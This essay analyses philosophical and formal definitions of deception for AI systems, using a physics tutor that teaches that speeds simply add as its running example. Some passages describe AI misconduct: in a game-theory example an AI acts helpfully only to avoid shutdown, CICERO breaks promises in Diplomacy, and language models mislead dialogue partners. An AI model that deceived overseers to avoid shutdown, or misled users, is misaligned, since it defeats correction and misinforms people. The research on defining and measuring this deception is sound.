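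### The 2026 line between persuasion and deception

Starace and colleagues distinguish deception from persuasion. In both, an agent influences someone to accept a proposition. The agent is persuading if it operates as though the proposition is true, and deceiving if it doesn't.

Whether the tutor persuades or deceives depends on which proposition the learner accepts. The tutor would itself rely on "speeds add closely enough for trains", so it persuades a learner who accepts only that. It wouldn't rely on "speeds add exactly and always", so it deceives a learner who accepts that, whether it needed the learner to accept the unlimited rule or merely foresaw that they would. The distinction between persuading and deceiving therefore doesn't accomplish what the repair does, and it would classify the tutors in the first and last rows of the table the same way.

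The definition also leaves unclear which of an agent's actions show what it operates on. Starace and colleagues explain the third condition for algorithms by saying that the algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". But the tutor would give the same lesson if speeds really did add exactly, and the weak signaller would also defend if it were strong. If only the lesson and the signal count, neither deceives, and the definition no longer covers its own standard example. If the tutor's private calculations about spaceships also count, the tutor does deceive, because those would change. The signaller, however, has no other actions in the game to count. Sahbane and colleagues avoid this problem because they require only that the signaller lack the belief.

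Starace and colleagues think such questions are easier for algorithms than for people, because the developer defines what an algorithm operates on. Developers who design a system to promote a proposition without encoding it as true have made an explicit choice, and they remain responsible even if they didn't realize that the system deceives. This applies clearly to a tutoring program with the exact rule in its calculator and the simple rule in its lesson plan, but less clearly to a language model that learned both rules from textbooks, since nobody specified which one it should operate on.

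*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines *persuasion* differently, as influencing people through their thinking or decision-making in a way they can in principle resist. It defines deception as manipulating people by inducing false beliefs. Neither definition refers to what the speaker believes. A learner could resist the tutor's rule by looking it up, so the lesson may be persuasion in this sense even if the learner believes the rule applies without limits.

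Starace and colleagues use the distinction to decide which research needs special safeguards. They propose four risk levels for research on deceptive algorithms and exclude systems that only persuade. If a tutor counts as deceptive but corrects the rule before the lesson ends, it might belong at the lowest level, which covers tutorial deception with a built-in reveal. A tutor that leaves the correction to a later course would probably belong at the second level, where researchers must keep their code in an isolated repository and log who uses it. A tutor for schoolchildren might rank higher still, because the proposal lists children among vulnerable people and sets the level by the worst score on any of its five measures of risk.

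## Counting foreseen false beliefs as intended

If the simple rule works only because it is easy to use, the learner's false belief is a side effect. Under the causal test, the tutor didn't intend that belief, even if the tutor was certain that every learner would form it. Criminal law can treat a side effect as intended when the person was certain it would happen.

The owner who bombs his plane for the insurance directly intends the payout but not the passengers' deaths, although he knows they will die. As Ashton notes, if serious crimes always required direct intent, any defendant could claim that the criminal outcome was only a side effect of what they wanted. English law therefore allows a jury to convict the owner of murder on the basis of oblique intent.

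The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. In England, intending serious injury is enough for murder, and the trial judge told the jury they could find that intention if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of one. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Under the direction it approved, a jury may not find intent in such a case unless death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Lord Steyn said the effect was that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result", but he added that "intent" need not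 have the same meaning throughout the criminal law, so a standard for murder doesn't automatically apply to deception.

Many American states use different terms. They have adopted at least parts of the Model Penal Code, a model statute with four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. People cause a result *knowingly* if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from their conduct. The plane owner therefore kills the passengers knowingly but not purposely. Similarly, we could say that the tutor causes a false belief knowingly but not purposely. We would still have to decide whether causing a false belief knowingly is enough for deception.

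Ashton lists four conditions for claiming compensation under the civil law of deceit: the defendant stated something as fact, knew it was false, intended the claimant to act on it, and the claimant did so to their detriment. The intention can be oblique, since it is enough that the defendant knew the claimant would almost certainly act on the statement. The tutor states a rule as fact, knows it is false and intends the learner to use it. A learner who passes a test on trains has suffered no detriment and so has no claim, but one who fails a test on spaceships might have one.

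### Ashton's two clauses

Ashton turns oblique intent into a formula. Suppose an agent takes an action a and intends some outcome o. For a chosen threshold C between 0 and 1, the agent obliquely intends a separate side effect s if either of these clauses holds:

- *Action clause:* P(s | a) > C, meaning that the side effect is likely enough given the action.
- *Success clause:* P(s | a, o) > C, meaning that the side effect is likely enough given the action and the intended outcome.

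The threshold replaces "virtually certain", which has no numerical definition in law. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it to be real, can still obliquely intend the deaths a real one would have caused.

Neither clause mentions the agent's utilities. Ashton considers this a practical advantage, because a court or developer may not know an algorithm's utilities. The action clause also doesn't require them to identify which outcome the agent intended, as long as it intended one.

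Ashton shows why the success clause is needed with a case in which the plane owner's bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. If he plants it, the passengers die with probability 0.015, so the action clause fails at any sensible threshold. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and if it explodes everyone dies. The probability of the deaths given a payout is therefore 0.015/0.015 = 1, and the success clause holds for any threshold below 1.

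Without the success clause, the owner could avoid oblique intent by using an unreliable bomb. In law, someone who aims directly at a result intends it even if he is unlikely to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target. The success clause applies the same principle to side effects. It follows a formulation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. According to that formulation, people intend a side effect if they know that it would occur in the ordinary course of events if they achieved their purpose.

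### Eighty false beliefs in a hundred

In the earlier example, the simple rule left all 100 learners with the false belief that speeds add without limit. Both probabilities are then 1, so the tutor obliquely intends the belief in every learner, whatever the threshold. Suppose instead that some learners guess that the rule has limits:

| | False belief | No false belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
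| Competent | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Not competent | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

For a learner picked at random, the action clause gives 80/100 = 0.80 and the success clause gives 78/90 ≈ 0.87. With a threshold of 0.85, the tutor meets only the success clause, which is enough for oblique intent, and with a threshold of 0.9 it meets neither. Both figures are well short of a virtual certainty and nearer to "highly probable", the standard that a trial judge applied in the 1970s case of a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. The House of Lords upheld her conviction by three votes to two, but later adopted a narrower test.

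The success clause probably shouldn't apply to the tutor. The plane owner can't get his payout without the explosion that kills the passengers, whereas a learner's competence doesn't produce the false belief. The success clause may give a higher figure only because learners who pay attention are more likely both to become competent and to absorb the rule. Ashton's formula ignores this difference, but the verbal definition in his companion paper requires the action to cause the side effect, either alone or together with the intended result. Under that definition, only the figure of 0.80 seems relevant to the tutor.

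Requiring causation also excludes beliefs the learners already had. It is common sense that speeds add, so many beginners probably believe it before the lesson. Without this requirement, if 80 of the 100 arrived with the belief and kept it, the action clause would still give 0.80, and with a threshold of 0.75 the tutor would obliquely intend a belief it did nothing to produce.

The result also depends on whether we consider one learner or the whole class. Suppose a better lesson left each learner with a 5 per cent chance of forming the false belief, independently of the others. In a class of 100, the chance that at least one forms it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. The tutor would then obliquely intend to mislead someone in the class, though not any particular learner. Ashton makes a similar point about automated systems, which can turn a tiny risk into a large one by repeating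 it. By this standard, almost any AI tutor with millions of users would obliquely intend to mislead someone, so it makes more sense to apply the test to each learner separately.

### The tutor and the headline

Ashton expects algorithms to cause criminal kinds of harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. A system that pursues one goal and has little common sense may give no weight to anything else.

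A hypothetical news app shortens headlines because people are more likely to finish reading short ones. It predicts that one short version will leave nearly every reader believing that a company has recalled all its baby food, when it has recalled only one batch. Readers would finish the headline just as often if they understood it correctly, so the app neither benefits from their mistake nor has a reason to prevent it.

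If deception requires direct intent to cause the false belief, the app doesn't deceive its readers, although it knowingly misleads them and doesn't care. If oblique intent is enough, the app does deceive them, but so does a tutor that knows nearly every learner will believe that speeds add without limit. In both cases, a shorter message serves the speaker's purpose and the false belief is a foreseen side effect. The tutor might have preferred to avoid the false belief, but Ashton's clauses contain only probabilities, so that preference doesn't affect the result.

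A definition based only on what speakers aim at and foresee therefore has to count both the app and the tutor as deceptive, or neither. Most people would presumably count only the app as deceptive.

### Whether deceiving has to be intended

The traditional definition that Mahon discusses requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, also requires an intention to deceive, and notes that most authors take this intention to be conscious. In everyday speech, people sometimes use "deceive" more broadly, for instance when a listener misses the irony in a remark and takes it literally. Wehofsits follows Carson in calling such cases unintentional "misleading" rather than deception.

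This works well for accidents like Steffi's ambiguous remark about Lewis. It works less well for the news app, which would also count as misleading people "unintentionally", even though it predicted the misunderstanding before publishing the headline.

Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, counts oblique intentions as intentions to deceive, and argues that many lies philosophers had thought involved no intention to deceive in fact involve an oblique one. A frightened witness, for example, might give false testimony only so that a gang will see him do it. He doesn't need the jury to believe him, but he knows that it almost certainly will. If oblique intentions count, he intends to deceive the jury. Sneddon (2024), in *Lying and oblique intention*, replies that Krstić is wrong about both his cases and the notion of oblique intention. If Sneddon is right, the witness merely foresees that the jury will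 be deceived, and the same goes for the tutor whose learners don't need the false belief.

Other accounts of deception don't require intention. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) addresses the problem that people can't carry out a plan to deceive themselves, because they would know about the plan. On a functional view, behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, even if nobody intends it to. For example, some fireflies attract prey by copying the mating signals of another species. Most biologists would call this deception, whether or not a firefly can intend to affect another animal's beliefs.

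On this view, whether a lesson is deceptive depends on why it stays in use. Misleading learners is part of the lesson's function if teachers keep using it because the false belief makes learners competent, but not if they keep using it because the arithmetic is easy. The causal test draws the same line between means and side effects, but it relies on what the tutor believes rather than on the lesson's history. If a company kept a misleading lesson because it raised test scores, the lesson would still be deceptive even if nobody noticed why it worked. But the functional view doesn't count the news app as deceptive, because the false belief about baby food contributes nothing to the headline's success.

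### Harmful and helpful side effects

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) tested whether people ordinarily call a foreseen side effect intentional. In a Manhattan park, 78 people each read a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme. In one version, the chairman learns that the programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. In the other, he learns that it will increase profits and also help the environment. In both, he replies that he doesn't care about the environmental effect and just wants to make as much profit as possible.

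Of those who read the harm version, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the help version, 77 per cent said he did *not* help it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 other people, who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers to capture a hill. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said the lieutenant put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said he did *not* take them out of it intentionally.

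Across both experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Participants who assigned more blame or praise also tended to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggests that this difference in ratings may explain the difference in what people call intentional.

Later studies mostly support the finding. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe had, according to FORRT's database entry *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. The entry also lists a second successful replication. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5 per cent called the effect intentional, while in the help version 92.5 per cent said it was not.

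One study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students, who each read one of 16 scenarios. Only 26 students read each scenario, but a difference as large as the German one should show up even in groups of that size. The failure to replicate may therefore be due to the scenarios or the population rather than to chance.

These results suggest that people would say the news app misled its readers intentionally, since a false alarm about baby food is a bad side effect. They don't show what people would say about the tutor, because a tutor may regret the false belief, whereas Knobe's chairman says outright that he doesn't care. Researchers also disagree about whether the responses reflect what "intentional" means or further assumptions about the chairman's attitudes. Knobe says that ordinary usage doesn't settle such questions.

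*Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska, 2024) tested stories much closer to the speed lesson. Participants read about teachers who knowingly gave false explanations, either to avoid confusing pupils with a more accurate one or to mislead them. In a story about Newton's laws of motion, 36.7 per cent agreed that the well-meaning teacher was lying, compared with 78.0 per cent for the teacher who wanted to mislead. In a later experiment, participants who read versions that gave no motive judged the teachers about the same as the well-meaning ones.

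Participants judged whether the teachers lied, not whether they deceived anyone, and the stories don't establish whether the pupils' false beliefs were means or side effects. But the results count against treating aims as irrelevant, even though more than a third of participants still called the well-meaning teacher a liar.

### Weighing the false belief

Adding a proportionality condition could separate the tutor from the news app. A foreseen false belief would then count as intended only if the benefit to the listener didn't justify it. The Model Penal Code similarly defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". The doctrine of double effect also requires a serious enough reason for allowing a bad side effect.

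In the speed lesson, the simple rule makes 90 learners competent and the full account makes 40, so the simple rule adds 50 competent learners. Suppose it also gives 80 learners the false belief. If each false belief is a tenth as bad as a competent learner is good, the total harm is 8 and the lesson is easily justified. If each is seven-tenths as bad, the harm is 56, which exceeds the benefit of 50, and the lesson is not justified. The harm equals the benefit when the ratio is 50/80 = 0.625. The app's readers, by contrast, each save perhaps a second and get a false alarm.

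The condition has to exclude benefits to the speaker, or the app's owners could justify almost any headline by pointing to their income. It also again requires putting values on outcomes, which Ashton's definition had avoided. Finally, it makes whether a statement is deceptive depend on whether the statement was worth making, although even a kind white lie is deception.

Ashton discusses a narrower exception from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, who holds that people can't obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it. An example is a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but that the fire would otherwise kill them. The exception might excuse a tutor that taught the simple rule to replace a worse misconception, such as the belief that a passenger walking forward on a moving train has the same speed over the ground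 as one sitting still. It wouldn't excuse the tutor in the speed lesson, whose purpose is to make learners competent.

The alternative is to accept that the tutor deceives and treat justification as a separate defence. Ashton notes that surgeons who perform risky life-saving operations may cause serious harm that counts as intended, directly or obliquely. They aren't guilty of a crime, because doctrines outside the theory of intent, such as the defence of necessity, excuse some intentional acts. Similarly, the tutor's deception could be justified, but "deceives" would remain a factual description, and anyone defending the lesson would have to justify it.

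This is reasonable for a court, which hears the defence before it punishes anyone, but it works less well as a rule for training AI systems. If developers penalize everything that meets the definition, they penalize the useful lesson along with the misleading headline. To avoid penalizing the lesson, they would have to build the defence into the penalty, which would again require weighing false beliefs against benefits.

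### A caveat that costs nothing

Often there is nothing to weigh. The tutor could say "This works for trains, but not for things that move close to the speed of light", without teaching any extra algebra. Einstein's warning to his readers took him only a few words. Suppose the tutor knows what such a caveat would do:

| Lesson | Competent learners | Learners with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule alone | 90 | 80 |
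| With a caveat that confuses nobody | 90 | 10 |
| With a caveat that confuses some learners | 70 | 10 |

If the caveat confuses nobody, leaving it out misleads 70 more learners and helps none. If it confuses some, leaving it out makes 20 more learners competent, so the tutor has a reason to omit it for the learners' sake. This suggests a duty to add a caveat whenever it leaves the listener no worse off. A foreseen false belief would then count against speakers who knew of such a caveat that would probably have prevented it.

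The news app breaches this duty. Adding "one batch of" to the headline might lose the app a few readers, but people who read the longer headline would lose nothing that matters to them. An indifferent speaker like the app therefore breaches the duty, but a teacher whose learners need the simpler lesson does not.

It also avoids the odd result of the three-part definition of deception, under which the tutor deceived only the learner who would have given up on hearing that the rule was inexact. The tutor may leave the caveat out for that learner, because it would do real harm, but should include it for a capable learner, whom it would not harm. An AI tutor that teaches learners one at a time could often tell the two kinds of learner apart.

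Some responses to Gaszczyk and Krogulska's stories may reflect a similar idea. One of their well-meaning teachers tells pupils that the planets move around the sun in circles, though he knows that the orbits are ellipses. Far more participants said that he was lying (56.7 per cent) than said so of the well-meaning teacher of Newton's laws. Gaszczyk and Krogulska suggest that people may have thought it would be easy to say "elliptical" instead of "circular". If so, they judged the teacher more harshly because he could easily have told the truth.

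The causal test of intent can't replace this duty. Suppose the tutor cares only about competence, and the caveat confuses nobody. The lesson with the caveat is then already as good for the tutor as the lesson without it, so no outcome has to be guaranteed to make them equal, and the minimal set of outcomes is empty. Compared with that alternative, the tutor intends nothing, however many learners it misleads. The duty has to be added to a definition based on direct intent, because a tutor that is indifferent to false beliefs doesn't aim to cause them.

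A tutor with a duty to add harmless caveats would have to consider their combined effect, because almost every statement in a beginner's lesson has exceptions, and 20 caveats that are each harmless could together make the lesson unreadable. The duty would also be too lenient if it strictly covered only harmless caveats. The tutor could then leave out a caveat that confused one learner but prevented 70 false beliefs, which seems wrong. To avoid this, we would have to weigh harms against benefits again, though only when a caveat does some harm.

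A speaker could also technically comply without preventing the false belief. If the tutor puts its warning in small print that nobody reads, 80 learners will still form that belief. Whether a caveat is good enough depends on what learners believe after the lesson.

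## Definitions that judge effects instead of intent

If what matters is what listeners believe after a message, deception could be defined by those beliefs alone, without reference to the speaker's intent. Having gained nothing from the mistake would then not excuse the news app's misleading headline, but it wouldn't excuse the tutor's lesson either.

### The incentive to deceive

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, leave out beliefs and intentions because it is contentious whether artificial agents have them. They instead compare how the listener acts with how the listener would act in other versions of the game. They start from a Nash equilibrium and define three incentives:

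- *Influence:* the speaker has an incentive to influence the listener's decision if that decision would have been different had the speaker followed some worse policy and the listener made the best response to it.
- *Signalling:* the speaker has an incentive to signal a fact if it has an incentive to influence the listener's decision, but would have none if the listener could observe the fact directly.
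- *Deception:* the speaker has an incentive to deceive the listener about a fact if it has an incentive to signal that fact, and the listener decides differently from how they would after observing it.

The paper's main example resembles the attack-or-defend game. An AI has a 50% chance of sharing a human's preferences, and the human wants to shut it down only if it doesn't. The AI cares far more about staying on than about anything else, so it always acts helpfully and the human never shuts it down. If the AI were helpful only when it shared the human's preferences, the human would shut it down half the time, so the AI has an incentive to influence the human. If the human could see which type of AI it was, the AI's behaviour would make no difference to the human's decision, so the AI also has an incentive to signal its type. The human would then shut down AIs that don't share the human's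 preferences, which currently stay on, so the AI has an incentive to deceive.

The speaker doesn't have to benefit from the listener's error. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli give an example called SmartVault, adapted from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a vault is equally likely to contain a diamond or not. An AI can see inside the vault, but a human can't. The AI gets 1 point if it reports the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and nothing if it says plainly whether the diamond is there. The human gets 1 point for correctly guessing whether the diamond is there.

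The AI always sends the coordinates, so the human learns nothing and has to guess. A plain report would have let the human guess correctly every time, and a human who could look inside wouldn't need the AI. All three incentives are therefore present, including the incentive to deceive. But the AI's utility doesn't depend on the human's guess, so under the later causal test of intent, the human's ignorance is a side effect.

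The human in SmartVault doesn't clearly have a false belief either, since someone who has to guess may be uncertain. Mahon would call this keeping a person ignorant, not deceiving them. In another example, an AI withholds an intelligence report it hasn't read, to prevent a nuclear launch that the report might prompt. This also counts as an incentive to deceive. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli think a definition this broad is useful for safety, because showing that a system has no such incentive rules out many kinds of deception. But they also see the breadth as a weakness, and they hoped in later work to separate intentional deception from deception as a side effect. The three-condition definition of 2023 does this by requiring the speaker to intend the listener's decision.

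In the speed lesson, the fact is which rule is correct, and the decision is the learner's answer to a question. We can use the full account as the alternative because the tutor gives the whole class one lesson, and giving the full account would be a worse policy for the tutor. A capable learner answers 63 miles per hour for the passenger on the train and would give the same answer after seeing the exact rule, so the tutor has no incentive to deceive this learner on that question. On the question about two bodies at half the speed of light, the same learner answers c instead of 0.8c, so the tutor does have an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the mistake. The tutor also has an incentive to deceive on the train question if the learner would give up after seeing the exact rule.

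### When the truth is best for the listener

These verdicts assume that learners can get lost in algebra, but the players in the 2022 definition always make the best possible response. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli prove that such a listener does best when the speaker is *truthful*, meaning that the listener always ends up acting as though they had observed the fact. Their theorem is for two players and relies on three assumptions:

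1. The listener always chooses a best response.
2. Observing the fact has no value or cost in itself for the listener.
3. The speaker affects the listener's utility only by affecting the listener's decision.

The proof relies on people being able to ignore information. A listener who observes a fact can still follow any policy they could have followed without it, so observing it can't leave them worse off. Hearing the fact from a truthful speaker has the same result as observing it.

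A fully rational learner therefore never needs the simple rule, because anyone who understood the exact rule and could calculate perfectly would see that uv/c² is negligible for trains and just add the speeds. Suppose nine problems in ten are about trains and the rest are about spaceships. Switching from the simple rule to the exact one would raise a rational learner's score from 90 to 100 per cent, but a learner who makes a mistake in half of all problems when using the exact rule would drop from 90 to 50 per cent.

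The second learner would do better to ignore the exact rule on train problems, but doesn't, so the theorem's first assumption fails. We could instead suppose that the learner responds as well as possible but finds the longer lesson exhausting. The third assumption then fails, because the tutor's choice affects the learner directly. Either way, we need a model of a learner with limited abilities to explain why anyone would teach a simplification.

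In equilibrium, a fully rational learner would also know the tutor's policy. If the tutor teaches beginners the simple rule whether or not it is exact, hearing the rule gives such a learner no reason to think it is exact. The lesson can produce a new false belief only in a learner who simply believes what the tutor says.

SmartVault includes one human limitation while still assuming that the human is rational. The AI sends the coordinates as a single message whether or not the diamond is there, so even a perfect reasoner can't learn anything from them. We could model the full account in the same way for learners who can't follow algebra. The exact rule would tell them nothing, and a tutor that insisted on giving it would be the one failing to signal the truth.

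### An outcome other than the truth

The 2022 definition compares equilibria of a game, which is hard to do for a chatbot. *AI Deception* by Park and colleagues (2023) is a survey with the same main title as the 2025 one. Under its plain-language definition, an AI system behaves deceptively if it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than seeking the truth.

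Park and colleagues don't require the system to have a goal of producing false beliefs, or even to have beliefs and goals in a literal sense. They think the risk depends on whether a system's pattern of behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. The word "systematically" in their definition excludes coincidences. Their clearest case is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances. Playing as France, it promised to defend England after arranging with Germany to attack it. Winning was the outcome other than the truth that the definition requires.

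They also include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because they learned to imitate human text. One study they cite found that models gave more such inaccurate answers when the user seemed less educated. A good tutor also gives less accurate answers to less educated people, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether a system is failing its users or teaching them.

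The tutor systematically leaves learners with a false belief, but it is unclear whether it is pursuing an outcome other than the truth. It "wants only that the learner understand", which could mean two things. The tutor is pursuing another outcome if its aim is for learners to get train problems right, but arguably not if its aim is for them to grasp how speeds combine, with the simple rule as a first step.

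Park and colleagues also word their definition in two ways, sometimes writing that the false beliefs come about "in the pursuit of" another outcome and sometimes "as a means to" one. Under the first wording, a tutor that aims at correct answers deceives every learner who forms the false belief. Under the second, it deceives learners only if the false belief helps produce the correct answers. The causal test of intent makes the same distinction.

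*Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) quotes a definition by the philosopher Leonard Dung that settles this ambiguity. For Dung, a system can deceive if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, through behaviour that occurs *because* the false beliefs help achieve the system's goals. Dung treats goals only as useful descriptions for predicting behaviour. Like the functional view of deception, this definition covers the tutor only if the tutor keeps the simple rule because learners need the false belief. So a definition can avoid mentioning intentions and still require most of what a test of intent requires.

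### Whether the tutor gains

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* replaces the outcome other than the truth with a benefit to the speaker. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if:

1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, whether direct or indirect,
2. the action is rational given the receiver's belief, allowing for limits on the receiver's reasoning, and
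3. the receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's own belief.

The survey leaves out intention so that researchers can detect deception from its causes and effects, without first settling whether a model has mental states. But the third condition still refers to what the signaller believes. It also doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false. Suppose a system believes a bridge is safe but tells a driver it is dangerous, because the system earns money when drivers take the ferry. If the bridge really is dangerous, the driver ends up with a true belief, but the signal still counts as deceptive.

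Suppose developers train the tutor with a reward of 1 for every problem that a learner gets right. When a learner answers 63 on the train question, the tutor gets a reward of 1. The answer is rational given the learner's belief that speeds add exactly, and that belief conflicts with the tutor's. All three conditions hold, so the tutor counts as deceiving the learner by helping them answer correctly. If the learner answers c on the half-light-speed question, the tutor gets no reward, so it doesn't deceive them unless the wrong answer benefits it in some other way.

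The survey's conditions don't require a conflict of interest, so the tutor can count as benefiting even though its reward only measures how well the learner does. Adding that requirement would separate the tutor from the weak signaller, which gains at the target's expense. But it would also exclude a system that flatters users who enjoy being flattered, and the survey counts this kind of flattery as deception. The survey also accepts continued use and good reviews as benefits, so nearly any system that people like would gain from what it tells them.

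It is also hard to say what counts as a benefit to an AI system. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, discusses an earlier definition that requires the speaker to benefit, as measured either by the system's training objective or by objectives inferred from its behavior in new situations. He finds the first measure too narrow and thinks the second brings back most of the difficulty of deciding what an AI system prefers, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

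The survey uses a stricter standard to separate deception from errors that happen to help the system. The signal has to become more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller. It also has to recur in similar situations, and experiments have to show that it affects the receiver's belief, the resulting action and the signaller's gain. A trained tutor meets the first two requirements because it learned to give the simple rule by earning more reward for it, and it gives that rule every time. It meets the third only if the reward comes through the false belief. A capable learner would answer 63 without that belief, so under this standard the tutor doesn't deceive this learner on the train question.

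### Measuring how much worse off the listener is

Other researchers measure the damage to the listener directly and ignore what the speaker gains. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, want a measure that can serve as both a test and a training reward. They don't base it on whether statements are true, because a true statement can mislead and a technically false one can bring a listener closer to the truth. A speaker may also have to leave things out for lack of time.

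Their example is Sam, who is selling a house, and Luca, who has to decide whether to view it. They measure deception by the listener's *regret*:

regret = expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − expected reward after hearing the speaker

If regret is positive, Sam is deceptive, because Luca would have been better off never talking to Sam. If it is negative, Sam is "altruistic", and if it is zero, Sam is neutral. The reward can measure how well the listener's choices turn out, which gives *task regret*, or how accurate the listener's beliefs are, which gives *belief regret*.

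Suppose a learner faces one train problem and one spaceship problem. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. Before the lesson, the learner would leave both blank, scoring 0. Afterward, the learner gets the train problem right and the spaceship problem wrong, again scoring 0. The tutor is altruistic if we count only the train problem, deceptive if only the spaceship problem, and neutral if both. With ten train problems for every spaceship problem, the tutor would be altruistic overall.

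Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive speakers were in a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. In all three, belief regret correlated with the ratings more strongly than task regret did (0.67 versus 0.34 for the house sale). Combining the two measures gave the strongest correlation, at 0.70 for the house sale but only 0.37 for the nutrition consultation, the closest of the three to teaching. So people seem to care about false beliefs as well as bad results, and the combined measure is least reliable where an expert advises a non-expert. The paper leaves open whether it is deceptive to make someone's beliefs slightly worse overall while improving the ones that matter for their task. The tutor does something very similar when it teaches people who will only ever need to know about trains.

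A follow-up, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, compares the listener's beliefs with the facts. It describes the world as a list of facts φ, each 1 if true and 0 if false. If b₀ is the listener's degree of belief in each fact before the conversation and bₙ is the same after n statements by the speaker, then

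belief misalignment = (total error of bₙ − total error of b₀) / n

where the total error is the sum of the differences between the beliefs and φ. Unlike the rational players of the 2022 definition, the listener in this model is naive and assumes that whatever the speaker states is very probably true.

Suppose a learner begins with a degree of belief of 0.5 in each of three claims:

- A: Walking forwards on a train increases your speed over the ground. (True)
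- B: Adding speeds is accurate enough for trains. (True)
- C: Adding speeds is exact at every speed. (False)

Treating each lesson as one statement gives:

| Lesson | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Total error | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Simple rule with a caveat the learner understands | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
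| Full account, learner gets lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

By this measure the simple rule brings the learner closer to the truth, so it isn't deceptive. But if the list contained only claim C, the same lesson would score +0.5. The modeler has to decide which facts matter, just as they had to decide which questions the learner would face in the response test.

Under this measure, a speaker can also make up for a lie with enough truths. If Luca starts with a degree of belief of 0.5 in each of five features of a house, and Sam describes four truthfully and lies about the garage, Luca's total error falls from 2.5 to 1. Most people would still say that Sam deceived Luca about the garage.

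The measure works better as a training signal, because it ranks lessons instead of only accepting or rejecting them. The lesson with the simple rule passes, but the version with a clear caveat scores much better. Training a tutor to minimize misalignment would therefore encourage it to include the caveat, at least if the list of facts contained claim C.

### What the dialogue experiments found

In the 2025 experiments, pairs of language models held conversations in four settings: a house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over a set of items. Separately prompted language models estimated the listener's beliefs and scored how deceptive the speaker was. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements and 0.67 for counting statements that a model judged deceptive.

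Another measure, which the paper calls "deceptive regret", correlated with people's ratings at 0.74. It records how much the listener's beliefs changed after each statement, regardless of whether they became more or less accurate. A lesson that corrected many false beliefs would therefore score highly for deception. The strong correlation suggests that these conversations contained little honest teaching, so the results may not apply to tutors.

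Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models, all now old, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1. The models deceived in about 26 per cent of their turns without being told to. Training them to follow instructions had mixed effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief misalignment for the smaller Llama 3.1 model fell from 0.44 to 0.13 when it gave nutrition advice. For the larger one, it rose from 0.20 to 0.67 when the model sold houses. This training seems to make a model more accurate when accuracy helps with the task and more misleading when persuasion helps.

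They also trained the smaller Llama to reduce belief misalignment in the house sale. Its misalignment score was 0.11, 77.6 per cent lower than the ordinary instruction-trained version's 0.49. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. This may only reflect that sellers do worse when they mislead fewer buyers, but a similar drop for a tutor could mean that fewer learners become competent.

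### What a better-informed listener would endorse

These measures need somebody to decide what the facts are. That is easy for the speed rule, but Tarsney worries about harder cases. An AI system that aimed to give people the right beliefs might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that they keep believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. He thinks AI systems shouldn't manage people this way, because the systems' developers or regulators would be choosing everyone's beliefs.

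He therefore uses the listener's own better-informed judgment as the standard. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about it further from those the listener would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. People are in these conditions when they:

1. have seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as whatever is on the public internet, and
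2. have had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

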